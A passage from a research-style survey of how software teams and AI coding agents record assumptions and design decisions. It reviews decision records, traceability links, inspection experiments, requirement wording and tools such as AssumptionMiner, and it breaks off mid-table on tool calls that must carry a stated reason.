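Obstacle analysis produced two possible repairs for the handbrake, and a team that picks one may later want to know why. The issue-based information systems (IBIS) notation, which comes from planning and policy debates, records issues, the positions people take on them, and the arguments for and against each position. For the handbrake, the issue is how the controller should learn that the driver wants to set off. Engine speed, a button and a voice command are positions, and the air conditioning is an argument against engine speed. Questions-Options-Criteria (QOC), which comes from user interface design, records the options for answering a question and the criteria for comparing them. Criteria for the handbrake might include "works in hot weather" and "gives the driver nothing extra to do".

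Both notations record the rejected alternatives, which the Software Engineering Institute's comments do not. But they were designed for people who deliberate together. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), neither these notations nor architecture decision records have a place to record on whose authority a decision was made or how to challenge it. This matters more when an agent fills in the record, because a reader needs to know whether any person agreed to the choice.

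Architecture decision records are the form that working programmers know best. Michael Nygard introduced the name in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record is a text file of one or two pages, which the team keeps with the code. It has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including bad ones. The team numbers the records in order and never reuses a number. If it reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it "superseded" and adds a reference to the new one. A team that chose the handbrake button might write this:

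> **ADR 12: Handbrake release by button**
>
> **Context:** Drivers want the handbrake to release when they set off. Under ADR 4, the controller releases it when the engine speeds up. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so a parked car can roll away.
>
> **Decision:** The controller will release the handbrake when someone presses a button on the dashboard, and will ignore engine speed.
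>
> **Status:** Accepted; supersedes ADR 4.
>
> **Consequences:** Starting the air conditioning no longer releases the brake. Each car needs a button and wiring. Drivers have to press the button when they set off.

This record follows the format and would be useful to a new colleague, but it omits an assumption. The design is safe only if the person who presses the button is a driver who wants to set off, rather than, say, a child in the passenger seat. The format doesn't prompt the writer to consider this. The record also doesn't mention the other repair, an exception for the air conditioning. Nygard wanted the context section to be neutral and factual, so readers can easily mistake an assumption written there for an established fact. Some longer templates have a separate field for assumptions, but van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture*,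 attribute the popularity of Nygard's format to how little effort it takes to adopt.

Nygard also limited these records to decisions that affect a system's structure or other major characteristics. *Lore* (2026) points out that smaller choices, such as how a function handles errors, are far more numerous and are the ones teams most often lose. Most of the choices in the mailing list example are smaller ones.

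### Links from assumptions to code and tests

Traceability links usually run from a requirement to code to a test. The team gives the requirement an identifier, the programmer cites it when changing the code, and the tester cites it in the test. But teams rarely give assumptions identifiers, so assumptions tend to be left out of these links. For the original handbrake, a test might raise the engine speed and check that the brake releases. That test would pass even in very hot weather, and no link would connect it to the assumption about air conditioning.

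Ostacchini and Wermelinger (2009), in *Managing assumptions during agile development*, describe how Ostacchini traced assumptions to tasks and code while managing a small group of programmers at an engineering consultancy. For three months in 2008, he kept a database of the assumptions behind the group's work. For each one he recorded a description, a category, how likely it was to hold, how much harm its failure would do, where it came from, whether any document stated it, and what the team should do about it. When an assumption changed, he added a new entry with the cause. Each entry could also hold a task number and a code revision number, so a reader could go from a failed assumption to the task that dealt with it and then to the changed lines of code.

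By the end, the database contained 50 assumptions. Only 20 were technical, and the other 30 concerned management or the wider organisation, which programmers might never have thought to record in code comments. Even with the links, the entries were not clear to everyone. Ostacchini asked two colleagues to rate independently how likely each assumption was to hold. The ratings from a programmer who worked with him every day closely matched his own (a correlation of 0.95), but those from the head of the IT department had almost no relation to his (−0.13). An agent's overseer is in a similar position to the department head, because both have to judge work they haven't followed.

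People also leave out links that they could have recorded. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, collected 1,060 architecture decision records from 36 repositories and looked for premises, meaning earlier decisions whose reversal would force a review of a later one. For example, the ninth record of a British government publishing tool describes a decision to store every revision of a document in the application's own database. That decision relies on the decision in the second record to have such a database, but the ninth record doesn't mention it. In a sample of 60 records, 16 of 58 premises went unmentioned. Two Claude models identified the premises, and a person who checked 32 of them agreed on 30 about whether the later record mentioned the premise.

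Searching for shared words found only 2 of the 16 unmentioned premises, while the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B found about two thirds of them. The model found 85% of all premises, and 68% of its suggestions were correct, so an engineer who reverses a decision could use its output as a list of things to check. It is less clear how often missing links cause trouble. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three cases where a team had replaced a decision but left a dependent one in force, although they checked fewer than half of the 66 replaced decisions for unmentioned dependencies.

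### Why few teams kept such records

*A survey on software architectural assumptions* (Yang, Liang and Avgeriou, 2016) covered 112 practitioners in China. The respondents considered assumptions about a system's architecture important, but only a few had identified and recorded any in their projects. The main reason they gave was a lack of methods and tools.

Research on the subject has been scattered too. The same three researchers reviewed 134 studies from 2001 to 2015 on assumptions in software development, and only 21 of the studies defined "assumption". For *What do you assume*, Corallo, Weber and colleagues (2024) looked for real examples of written security assumptions, but found so few in public that they interviewed nine security researchers instead.

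Architecture decision records have spread further, but about half of the more than 900 GitHub repositories studied in *Context Matters* (2026) had fewer than five. This suggests that many teams tried the practice and gave up, although some may have made few major decisions. The study included only repositories with at least one record, so it can't show how many projects never start keeping them.

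A lack of tools can't be the whole explanation. The Software Engineering Institute had a working tool in 2004, and its programmers did not find it burdensome ("It's just like writing comments"). The institute still dropped the project because it mainly wanted to make separate systems work together. That required recording assumptions before coding began, but organisations write their requirements and designs in too many different ways. Ostacchini's team also stopped using its simple database after the trial.

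The person who writes a record often gains little from it. Nygard advised programmers to write as if to a future developer, and the praise he reported came from people who had joined projects later and read the records. The writer has to do the work now, usually under a deadline, and may have left by the time anyone benefits. Ostacchini needed more than three hours a week at first to find and record assumptions, and just under two by the end. His team was already doing well, and he had no clear evidence of a benefit to persuade it to continue. The programmers at the Software Engineering Institute were more enthusiastic, probably because they learned quickly from weekly reviews when they were on the wrong track.

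Records also go out of date, because programmers who change the code have to remember to update a separate document, and nothing breaks if they forget. Nygard kept his records short for this reason, arguing that nobody updates large documents. *Lore* reports that even short decision records routinely go stale, and proposes putting the reasons for a change in the commit message, the note that a programmer attaches to each saved change. The message stays with the code it describes, but a later change somewhere else can still make its assumptions false.

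The hardest obstacle to recording assumptions is that people don't notice many of their own. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) lists four reasons why a customer may fail to tell an analyst something: the customer may hide it on purpose, not realise that it matters, be unable to put it into words, or not know that they know it. Only a customer who is hiding something could simply decide to write it down. Ostacchini found that he couldn't spot new assumptions during meetings, even while running a study of assumptions, so he had to go back through the documents once a week. Only 11 of his 50 assumptions dated from the trial period. The other 39 were older and came to light when they changed or failed.

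### What changes when software writes the record

The effort of writing records has fallen the most. In a discussion that van Heesch and colleagues held with 22 practitioners and researchers in July 2026, several participants named writing decision records as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI in their work. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) presents a group of AI agents that drafts decision records from meeting transcripts. In a trial with five meetings, it captured most of the decisions that experts had identified. The reduced effort also makes it practical to record minor decisions. Wu designed AssumptionMiner for routine decisions that are too numerous to write up by hand.

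Decision records also become useful sooner when developers work with coding agents. These agents often retain nothing between sessions, and participants in the discussion used the records as the agents' memory. A developer who has an agent write a record today may therefore save time tomorrow, instead of only helping an unknown colleague years later. This gives the developer a reason to keep the record up to date, and some participants already had AI revise their records as the code changed. An agent can do that only if it recognises that a change affects an old assumption, and models that find unwritten premises could help with this.

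Automation helps less with unnoticed assumptions. An agent that sees only one reading of an instruction has no alternative to record, and the experiments on clarifying questions suggest that this happens often. A second model that reads the finished work may find some of what the agent missed, but it has no direct access to what the person who gave the instruction intended. One participant stopped giving agents one-line prompts because the agent "assumes things that I thought a different way", and now writes a detailed plan first.

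When agents write the decision records, the effort shifts from writing them to reading them. A programmer has to think a decision through to write a record of it, but can approve a finished record without doing so. Van Heesch and colleagues call this "fly-by approval" and compare it to clicking away cookie banners, because people who are asked for confirmation often enough agree by habit. They warn that people who do this gradually lose their understanding of the system they are responsible for. Not every team leaves all of its writing to agents, though. One participant described a document of architectural rules that bind both programmers and agents, but that only people may edit because it has to be short and precise.

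## Which of these practices have been shown to catch errors?

Agents can write assumption records with little effort, but people need time to read them, which is worthwhile only if such practices catch errors. The strongest evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the practice and keep other conditions as similar as they can. Data from past projects can show that teams with a certain habit have fewer defects, but those teams may be more careful in general. Case reports describe one team's experience, usually without a comparison.

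Researchers have proposed far more practices than they have tested. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (2024), Frattini, Fucci and colleagues cite an earlier review of theirs in which only 18% of publications on requirements quality showed empirically that a supposed defect does any harm.

### Giving each reader a specific task

Inspection, in which several people systematically read a document to find defects, has the most experimental support. Porter, Votta and Basili tested different ways of reading with 48 graduate students (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995). Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*).

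Teams of three inspected the requirements for a water level monitor and for a car's cruise control. Each person read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to agree on a list of defects. The researchers found 42 defects in one document and 26 in the other, none of them planted, and counted how many of these each team reported.

Every reader received a list of defect types, and the unguided readers received nothing else. Checklist readers also had questions to answer, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. The averages below come from the published team results.

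| Share of known defects found | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professional teams | 25% | 16% | 38% |

Porter and Votta report that scenarios raised detection from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals, compared with unguided and checklist reading combined. Part of the professionals' gain comes from the checklist teams' poor results, which lowered the baseline. The professionals' 38% is also an average of only four inspections by three teams. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because both groups did significantly better with scenarios.

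The scenarios addressed only about half of the defects that the checklist covered, yet the teams that used scenarios found more defects overall. Teams that began with scenarios had to keep using them, because they could hardly forget the procedure, so they may have found more defects just because they were more able. The documents were also shorter than industrial ones and mostly written in a formal notation that few companies use.

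The team meetings produced no net gain in defects found. Professionals discovered a further 5.0% of the defects in their meetings, but left 6.7% off the joint list even though a member had already found them. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked the finders out of these defects, or that the finders forgot them.

Perspective-based reading assigns each reader a role instead of a type of defect. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, reports a test of the technique with developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. A reader acting as tester writes a test for each requirement, one acting as designer drafts a design, and one acting as user writes a manual. The tester also deliberately looks for interpretive choices, because the instructions for that role include a question about "other interpretations of this requirement that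 the implementor might make".

Twelve developers took part in a 1994 pilot and 14 others in the main run in 1995. Everyone first read two documents in their usual way, then learned one of the roles and read two more. This time the researchers had planted defects, such as 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine. The participants worked alone, and the researchers combined their lists of defects to simulate every possible team of three.

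| Run and documents | Usual reading | Perspective-based reading | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The *p*-values come from reshuffling the participants between groups. In 1995, for instance, there were 3,003 ways to divide the 14 readers of the general documents into two groups of the right sizes. If the technique made no difference, the real division would be equally likely to have any rank among them. It ranked second, which gives a *p*-value of 2/3,003, or about 0.0007.

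The main weakness is that everyone used the new technique second. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who have learned a detailed procedure may keep applying it when told to read normally. But any benefit from practice then looks like a benefit of the technique, and the reshuffling can't separate the two.

Later experiments mostly support perspective-based reading, though less uniformly than summaries suggest. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists an experiment with 50 students in which perspective-based reading beat checklists, along with replications that support Basili and colleagues. It also counts work by Giedre Sabaliauskaite and colleagues as support. But in one of their experiments, on design diagrams, checklist readers found 70% of the defects and perspective-based readers found 69%, according to *An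 Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009). The checklist readers did take longer.

The technique is supposed to work because readers in different roles notice different things, but Regnell, Runeson and Thelin's results in *Are the perspectives really different?* suggest that a team with several perspectives may find no more errors than a team with one. The benefit may instead come from having to make something from each requirement, such as a test, because a reader can't write a test without deciding what the requirement means.

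There is only weak evidence that generic checklists help catch errors. The 2009 study found no significant difference between people who read code with a checklist and people who read it without guidance, and it cites an experiment by Lanubile and Visaggio with the same result for requirements.

These comparisons are old, and researchers now tend to study other questions. For example, *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) compares inspecting requirements written as text with inspecting requirements drawn as diagrams.

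### Does ambiguous wording cause mistakes?

Inspectors can waste time on harmless flaws. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) therefore counts a flaw in a requirement as a defect only if it affects a later activity. Researchers have applied this test to the passive voice and ambiguous pronouns, both of which textbooks advise against.

The objection to the passive is that it can hide who acts. For example, "All transaction details shall be obtained from the Statement Database" doesn't mention what has to obtain them. Femmer and colleagues gave 15 students seven requirements each, in either the active or the passive voice. The students drew a domain model of each requirement, a diagram of the people and things it involves and the relationships between them. Students who read passive sentences left out more relationships, but they didn't leave out significantly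 more people or things, although the objection predicts that they would.

*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) reanalysed the same 105 diagrams, allowing for differences in the students' skill and for the fact that leaving out a thing means also leaving out its relationships. In the resulting statistical model, passive voice led to more missing relationships in 34% of cases, fewer in 17%, and the same number in the rest.

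Even the 34% figure depends on what the analysts assume about causes. In *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses*, Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024) separated the steps of the reanalysis and found that the figure becomes 51% without the extra allowances and 39% with a different set. They could check this because the reanalysis included a diagram of its causal assumptions, a small example of a recorded assumption helping a later reader.

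Frattini and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 25 people from industry and universities. Each drew models for four single-sentence requirements: one without a known flaw, one in the passive voice, one with an ambiguous pronoun, and one with both flaws. The table gives the predicted share of cases in which a flaw leads to more, or fewer, mistakes than clean wording.

| Mistake in the diagram | Passive: more | Passive: fewer | Pronoun: more | Pronoun: fewer |
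|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing person or thing | 32.5% | 29.6% | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Missing relationship | 45.0% | 25.0% | 51.2% | 20.2% |
| Wrong relationship | 11.5% | 10.5% | 44.6% | 5.2% |

Ambiguous pronouns did much more harm, especially by leading people to connect the wrong things. In one example from the paper, a data processing unit must store telemetry for scientific evaluation, and "it" must comply with certain principles of data storage. A reader who takes "it" to mean the data will draw a different diagram from one who takes it to mean the unit. Both diagrams will be complete, but neither will record that the reader chose an interpretation. In an older experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, students misinterpreted 20–37% of ambiguous pronouns when they translated requirements into a more formal notation.

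The main weakness is that people rarely read a requirement as an isolated sentence. When Krisch and colleagues asked domain experts to judge requirements written in the passive voice, the experts found most of them unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing actor. Frattini and colleagues also cite two studies in which ambiguity in general had a negligible effect on later work, perhaps because people clear up many ambiguities by talking, which an agent can't do if it doesn't ask questions.

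*The Software Engineering Simulations Lab* (2025) is a first attempt to measure how badly written requirements affect AI agents. The researchers wrote five requirements for a game of battleships and a second version with six flaws, including inconsistent terms and passive voice. Agents implemented and merged 38% of the clean requirements and 30% of the flawed ones. The share that passed all the unit tests, which other agents had written, was 26% for the clean version and 20% for the flawed one. This was a feasibility study of one small program. The researchers combined the flaws on purpose to get a larger effect, so we can't tell from the result which flaw mattered.

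### Following links and reading reasons

Inspection catches errors before the work begins, whereas traceability links are meant to help when someone changes it later.

*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports an experiment in which 71 participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. Each participant had traceability links for half of the tasks. With links, participants were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

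The effects are large, and the design is sound because the same people worked under both conditions. But the participants only sketched their solutions on paper, so nobody ran the changed software. They also received the links ready-made. In practice, someone has to create the links and keep them correct, and many are missing, just as Sandulu and colleagues found that decision records left premises unmentioned.

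Rempel and Mäder (2017), in *Preventing Defects*, measured how completely the links that teams had made in 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects supported four development activities. For three of the four, more complete links were associated with a lower defect rate. This agrees with the experiment and extends it to real software, but it is a correlation. A team that links its requirements carefully probably also tests carefully, and a statistical model can't fully adjust for testing habits that weren't measured.

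*Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 228 organisations, found that links of this kind are already common. It also found that organisations rarely change their requirements specifications after writing them, so a programmer may follow a link correctly and arrive at a requirement that no longer describes what anyone wants.

Written reasons for decisions also have some experimental support. In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006), 50 master's students made design decisions after requirements had changed. Both individuals and teams decided more effectively when they had documentation of the reasons behind earlier decisions, and their efficiency did not change. The evidence is limited because all the participants were students and the researchers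 measured the decisions themselves, not defects in a finished program.

*The Value of Design Rationale Information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) divided design rationale documentation into categories, one of which was assumptions, and reported two experiments with 75 master's students in total. The value of an item depended on its category and on the reader's task. Keeping only the items that readers had needed at least half of the time cut the documentation roughly in half. This is evidence for keeping records selective. The experiments measured which information people needed for a task, but not whether having the assumptions helped them avoid mistakes.

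### Assertions in working software

Assertions are the only form of assumption record that can signal a problem without anyone reading them. *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Faults* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) examined two commercial components at Microsoft whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with more assertions per line of code had significantly fewer faults per line. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in open-source C and C++ programs, where functions with assertions had significantly fewer defects.

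Both results are correlations and have the same problem as the traceability results. Programmers who write assertions may be more careful or understand that code better. They may also add assertions mostly where the right condition is obvious, and they could be making fewer mistakes there anyway.

The Microsoft study also offers more direct evidence that assertions catch errors, since they had found a large percentage of the faults in the components' bug database. When a failed assertion leads to a bug report, it has caught an error, whatever explains the lower fault density, although testing might have caught some of the same faults later.

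### Where the dangerous errors came from

None of these studies shows how often a wrong assumption causes a serious error. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft tended to have different causes from the others. They arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because people misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

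These origins closely match a wrong requirement and a wrong domain assumption. Lutz's data give good reason to examine assumptions, but they cover only two spacecraft projects by one organisation with unusually demanding engineering. The study has no comparison group, and it can't show that a written record would have prevented the errors.

Ordinary companies report related problems. Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their survey, in which missing completeness checks and poor methods for finding out what customers need were important causes of trouble. These are respondents' own explanations, so they are weaker evidence than Lutz's analysis of recorded errors.

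### Do late errors really cost many times more?

The usual argument for this early effort is that errors become much more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. In a well-known set of figures from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, a requirements error costs 1 unit to fix during requirements work, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Other figures show a steeper rise. At one workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early in a large project.

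Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced these figures in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related works. They give the example of a table in which other researchers presented nine sets of figures as study results. Only Boehm's set came from real project data, and several of the others were made-up illustrations.

Some older data had shown much smaller differences. Boehm himself published a flatter curve for small projects. On a million-line missile defence system, design changes took about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing. For certain non-critical defects at NASA's Johnson Space Center, the average fix took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

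Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The table gives the time per defect for defects introduced in the requirements phase. Half of these defects took longer than the median, and one in ten took longer than the time in the last column.

| Phase in which the team removed the defect | Median, minutes | Slowest tenth took over, minutes |
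|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The times didn't rise steadily, and no increase was close to fiftyfold. The only significant difference was for defects from the planning phase, which took about three times as long to fix in unit testing as in a requirements review. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect may be a relic that still occurs in some kinds of project. Boehm's figures date from a period when programmers had far poorer tools for changing code.

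This is strong evidence against a universal multiplier, but weaker evidence that delay doesn't make defects slower to fix. Requirements defects took roughly twice as long to fix in integration and system tests as in a requirements review. Fixing times varied so much that a real doubling could easily fail the statistical test. About a quarter of fixes were simple changes to documentation.

The sample is also unusual because every project used the Team Software Process, in which developers plan in detail, review their own work and have colleagues inspect it. The researchers disclose that two of them work for an organization that promotes this method. Most projects were small, with a median length of about two months. The teams found 44% of their defects before coding, so they may have removed the errors that would have taken a lot of work to fix later.

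The most important gap is that the data end before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found steep increases even before delivery, so their data should have shown the effect too. That is a fair answer to the old curve, but they measure only the working time needed to fix a defect, not the harm it does in the meantime. Changing the agent's definition of "inactive" would take a minute on either Thursday or Monday, but the customer records would be saved only if it were changed on Thursday. The case for catching an agent's wrong assumption early is therefore strongest when the action can't be undone, and it doesn't depend on Boehm's figures.

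### Ranking the evidence

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of recording assumptions. To do that, researchers would need to give similar people the same task, have only some of them record their assumptions, and count the errors each group caught. The inspection experiments tested ways of reading, and the traceability experiments gave participants links to requirements. Falessi, Briand and colleagues included assumptions as a category but did not count errors.

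That leaves the two case reports described earlier, from the Software Engineering Institute and from Ostacchini's team. The institute's reviewers caught wrong assumptions, but its study had no comparison group, and the reviewers' weekly discussions may have mattered more than the records. Ostacchini's team had no clear evidence of a benefit.

The table below ranks the practices by the strength of the evidence that they catch or prevent errors. Checklists and active wording rank low because researchers tested them and found little benefit.

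| Practice | Best evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspection with a specific task for each reader | Several controlled experiments, some with professionals | Teams usually found more defects | Few teams, and some replications found no advantage |
| 2. Traceability links | One controlled experiment and data from 24 projects | 50% more correct solutions; fewer defects | Participants received ready-made links; careful teams may differ in other ways |
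| 3. Replacing ambiguous pronouns | Two small experiments | Fewer wrong relationships in diagrams | Isolated sentences or student readers |
| 4. Recording reasons for decisions | Controlled experiments with students | Better decisions after a change | No count of defects in software |
| 5. Assertions | Correlations and bug records | Fewer faults where assertions are denser | Careful programmers may write more assertions |
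| 6. Goal models and obstacle analysis | One small trial of an extended method | Clearer and more consistent analyses | Experts rated the analyses, and nobody counted errors |
| 7. Generic checklists | Several controlled experiments | Usually no better than unguided reading | A checklist for one specific problem might do better |
| 8. Replacing the passive voice | Two small experiments and a reanalysis | Little or no benefit | Isolated sentences |
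| Not ranked: recording assumptions as such | Two case reports | Reviewers caught some wrong assumptions | No comparison with similar work without records |

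## How can an agent write down its interpretive choices?

An agent can record an interpretive choice before it acts, in the same step as the action, or after it has finished. The marketing manager would prefer the first, because she could then change "delete" to "unsubscribe" while she still has all her customer records. But an agent often doesn't know in advance what it will have to decide.

GitLab's *Decision log* describes a record, still at the design stage, that GitLab's project-management software for programmers would give to an agent whenever it starts to plan a task. Each entry has a description, an author, a date and a status, which is either pending or decided. This suits decisions that people already know about, but an agent may not discover other choices until it starts work. For example, if the customer table has a "subscribed" column, an agent that hasn't opened the table may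 have no reason to think of unsubscribing anyone.

Agents update other plans as they work. *ExecPlans and PLANS.md* (2026) describes a plan format for OpenAI's Codex in which the agent must keep a running list of its main choices and its reasons for them. A separate list holds surprises, along with the commands or error messages that revealed them. An agent that found the "subscribed" column halfway through could record both the discovery and what it decided to do about it.

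A record made afterwards can cover every choice that shaped the result, but some of the reasons will be lost. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched commit messages, issue reports, pull requests, code reviews and comments for the reasons behind 63 code changes in five open-source Java projects. They found the goal of 61 changes and the need behind 34, but alternatives for only 9 and constraints for none. Their tool Argus, which uses a language model to search the same documents, found 93.2% of the sentences that gave a goal, need or alternative, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were correct. No search can recover an alternative that nobody wrote down. The study looked at changes made by human programmers. An agent's action log preserves more of what the agent saw, but a list of commands doesn't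 include the ones it decided against.

Late records are also harder to trust. *Record Sufficiency* borrows a rule from American administrative law, under which courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. A reason written later may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it from an excuse. The paper therefore proposes a check that flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. An AI agent can do a lot in 24 hours, so a check on its records would need a much shorter limit. The surrounding software would also have to supply the timestamps.

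### Extracting assumptions from finished code

AssumptionMiner, the system whose definition of an implicit assumption appeared earlier, is the most fully worked-out way to make records afterwards. Wu presents the records as a joint product of writing the code, but in the published algorithm the code comes first and a separate call to a model extracts the assumptions. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes code from the developer's prompt.
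2. A model receives the prompt and the code, with an instruction in two phases. It first lists every design decision in the code that the prompt didn't require, and names a realistic alternative for each. It then turns the list into structured records.
3. An ordinary program links each record to the lines of code that carry out the decision.
4. The developer reads the records beside the code and can confirm them, edit them or pick an alternative.
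5. If the developer changes an assumption, a model rewrites only the linked lines.

Each record has an identifier, a category, a description of the assumption, a reason, a list of alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity (low, medium or high) that a person can override. Step 3 adds the file and line numbers. The recorded reason may be wrong, because the model in step 2 infers it from the finished code and may not be the model that made the choice.

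The six categories came from 30 samples of generated code. The last column gives the share of the 180 tasks in Wu's benchmark that contain at least one assumption in that category.

| Category | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The list is never empty | 86% |
| Data format | The function returns positions, not values | 75% |
| Error policy | The function returns an empty list if there is no answer | 81% |
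| Persistence | Sessions stay in memory and are lost on a restart | 4% |
| Performance | A faster method is worth the extra memory | 76% |
| Security | MD5 is good enough for passwords | 3% |

These are categories of programming decisions. Deleting records instead of unsubscribing customers would probably count as persistence, but defining "inactive" as twelve months without an opened email doesn't clearly fit any category. An agent that does office work would need at least one more category, for what the words in an instruction refer to.

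A linking program connects each recorded assumption to the code using a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammar as nested branches. A function contains statements, for example, and a statement contains names and values. The program takes keywords from the record's description and alternatives, then searches for them in the parts of the tree that usually implement that category of decision, such as error-handling blocks for an error policy. It selects the smallest branch that contains all the matches. For the assumption that passwords are hashed with MD5, that branch is the body of a function named "hash_password".

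If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, a stronger method, the system sends a model the old assumption, the new one, and the linked lines with up to five lines of context on either side. It then pastes the model's rewrite back into the file. If an assumption is linked to several regions, the system works from the bottom of the file up so that the line numbers of the remaining regions stay correct. In this example, the model rewrote the hashing function and left the session code unchanged.

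### How well the extraction works

The benchmark has 180 Python tasks, each about 11 lines of code, with 676 assumptions in total. GPT-4o wrote the reference list of assumptions. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the list for 30 of the tasks and kept 109 entries. For the other 150 tasks, a system's score measures how closely it agrees with GPT-4o.

Two quantities describe how well a system did. Precision is the share of its proposed assumptions that match one on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that it found. A system can raise its recall by proposing everything it can think of, or its precision by proposing only the most obvious item. The F1 score combines the two so that neither trick works:

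F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best result with open models came from combining two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Together they had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, which gives an F1 of 0.816. The best method without a language model, which reads only the comments in the code, scored 0.225.

The 0.816 is much less impressive than it looks, because any assumption in the right category counts as a match. In one of Wu's examples of errors, the model generated the assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, although the code contains no such rule. Under category matching, this could be counted as finding the MD5 assumption, since both are about security. Four of the categories each occur in at least three quarters of the tasks. Based on the published frequencies, a program that proposed one assumption in each of those four categories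 every time, without reading the code, would score about 0.82.

A stricter score also requires the description to refer to the same decision as the reference. On this score, the combined models fall to 0.662, and Qwen alone gets 0.654. Judging by the number of proposals behind the 0.662, the combined models missed about a third of the reference assumptions, and about a third of their proposals matched nothing. The score is approximate because a program checks whether two descriptions mean the same thing by comparing numerical representations of the sentences, and its results matched a human judge's on only 24 of 30 test pairs. GPT-4o scored 0.806, but on a reference list it had written itself.

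Only the stricter score is useful for an audit. Nearly every program contains some decision about errors, so telling an overseer that one exists doesn't help her much. If the decision is described wrongly, she may confirm a choice the agent never made and leave the real one unexamined.

Another problem is that the method used to combine the two models keeps only one record per category for each program. In the earlier exercise about finding two numbers that add up to a target, the code stopped at the first pair it found and returned an empty list if there was none. Wu classifies both choices as error policy, so the combined system could report only one of them.

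The benchmark also allows a rough comparison between recording choices before and after the work. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, Wu had a model list the questions it would ask before writing the code. These matched the reference assumptions with an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the two-phase prompt applied to finished code. Questions that matched nothing could still have been good ones to ask, because they covered things that might have mattered and the reference list contained what the code actually did.

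Links and revisions were less reliable than one would want for tracing. On the 109 checked assumptions, the linking program selected roughly the right lines 56.9% of the time, slightly less often than a plain keyword search (60.6%). Using a language model for this step raised the figure to 64.2%. When the researcher changed one assumption per task, the system's edits were the smallest of any method tested, but only 83.3% of the revised programs compiled. When a model instead received the whole code and edited it in place, every program compiled, and the edits were only moderately larger.

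Most of the failures came from what Wu calls cascading edits. In the login example, one assumption is that the program uses MD5, and another is that it returns "False" for a wrong password. The code for the second assumption was written to fit the first. After the change to bcrypt, those lines no longer fit, but the system leaves them unchanged because they belong to a different record. Wu suggests checking all the links again after each revision. A record should therefore list the other assumptions that depend on it, as well as the code. Compiling also doesn't show that a revised program behaves as the new assumption requires, and nobody tested this.

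### Requiring a reason with every command

A record made at the moment of action avoids having to reconstruct the choice. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) adds one extra field to each tool the model can use, for its reasoning. If *f* is the original tool and *P* its ordinary inputs, the new tool *f′* satisfies

f′(P, think) = f(P)

which means that the reasoning has no effect on what the tool does. The model has to write it before the other inputs, however, so it can influence which values the model chooses. An agent about to call a delete tool would first have to write why it was deleting these records.

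The Epistemic Agent, an experimental coding agent, makes such a field compulsory. Its tool for running commands takes the command, a type and a reason, and rejects any call without all three. The agent must choose one of seven types:

| Type | When the agent should use it |
|---|---|
| collect-info | To look at something without changing it |
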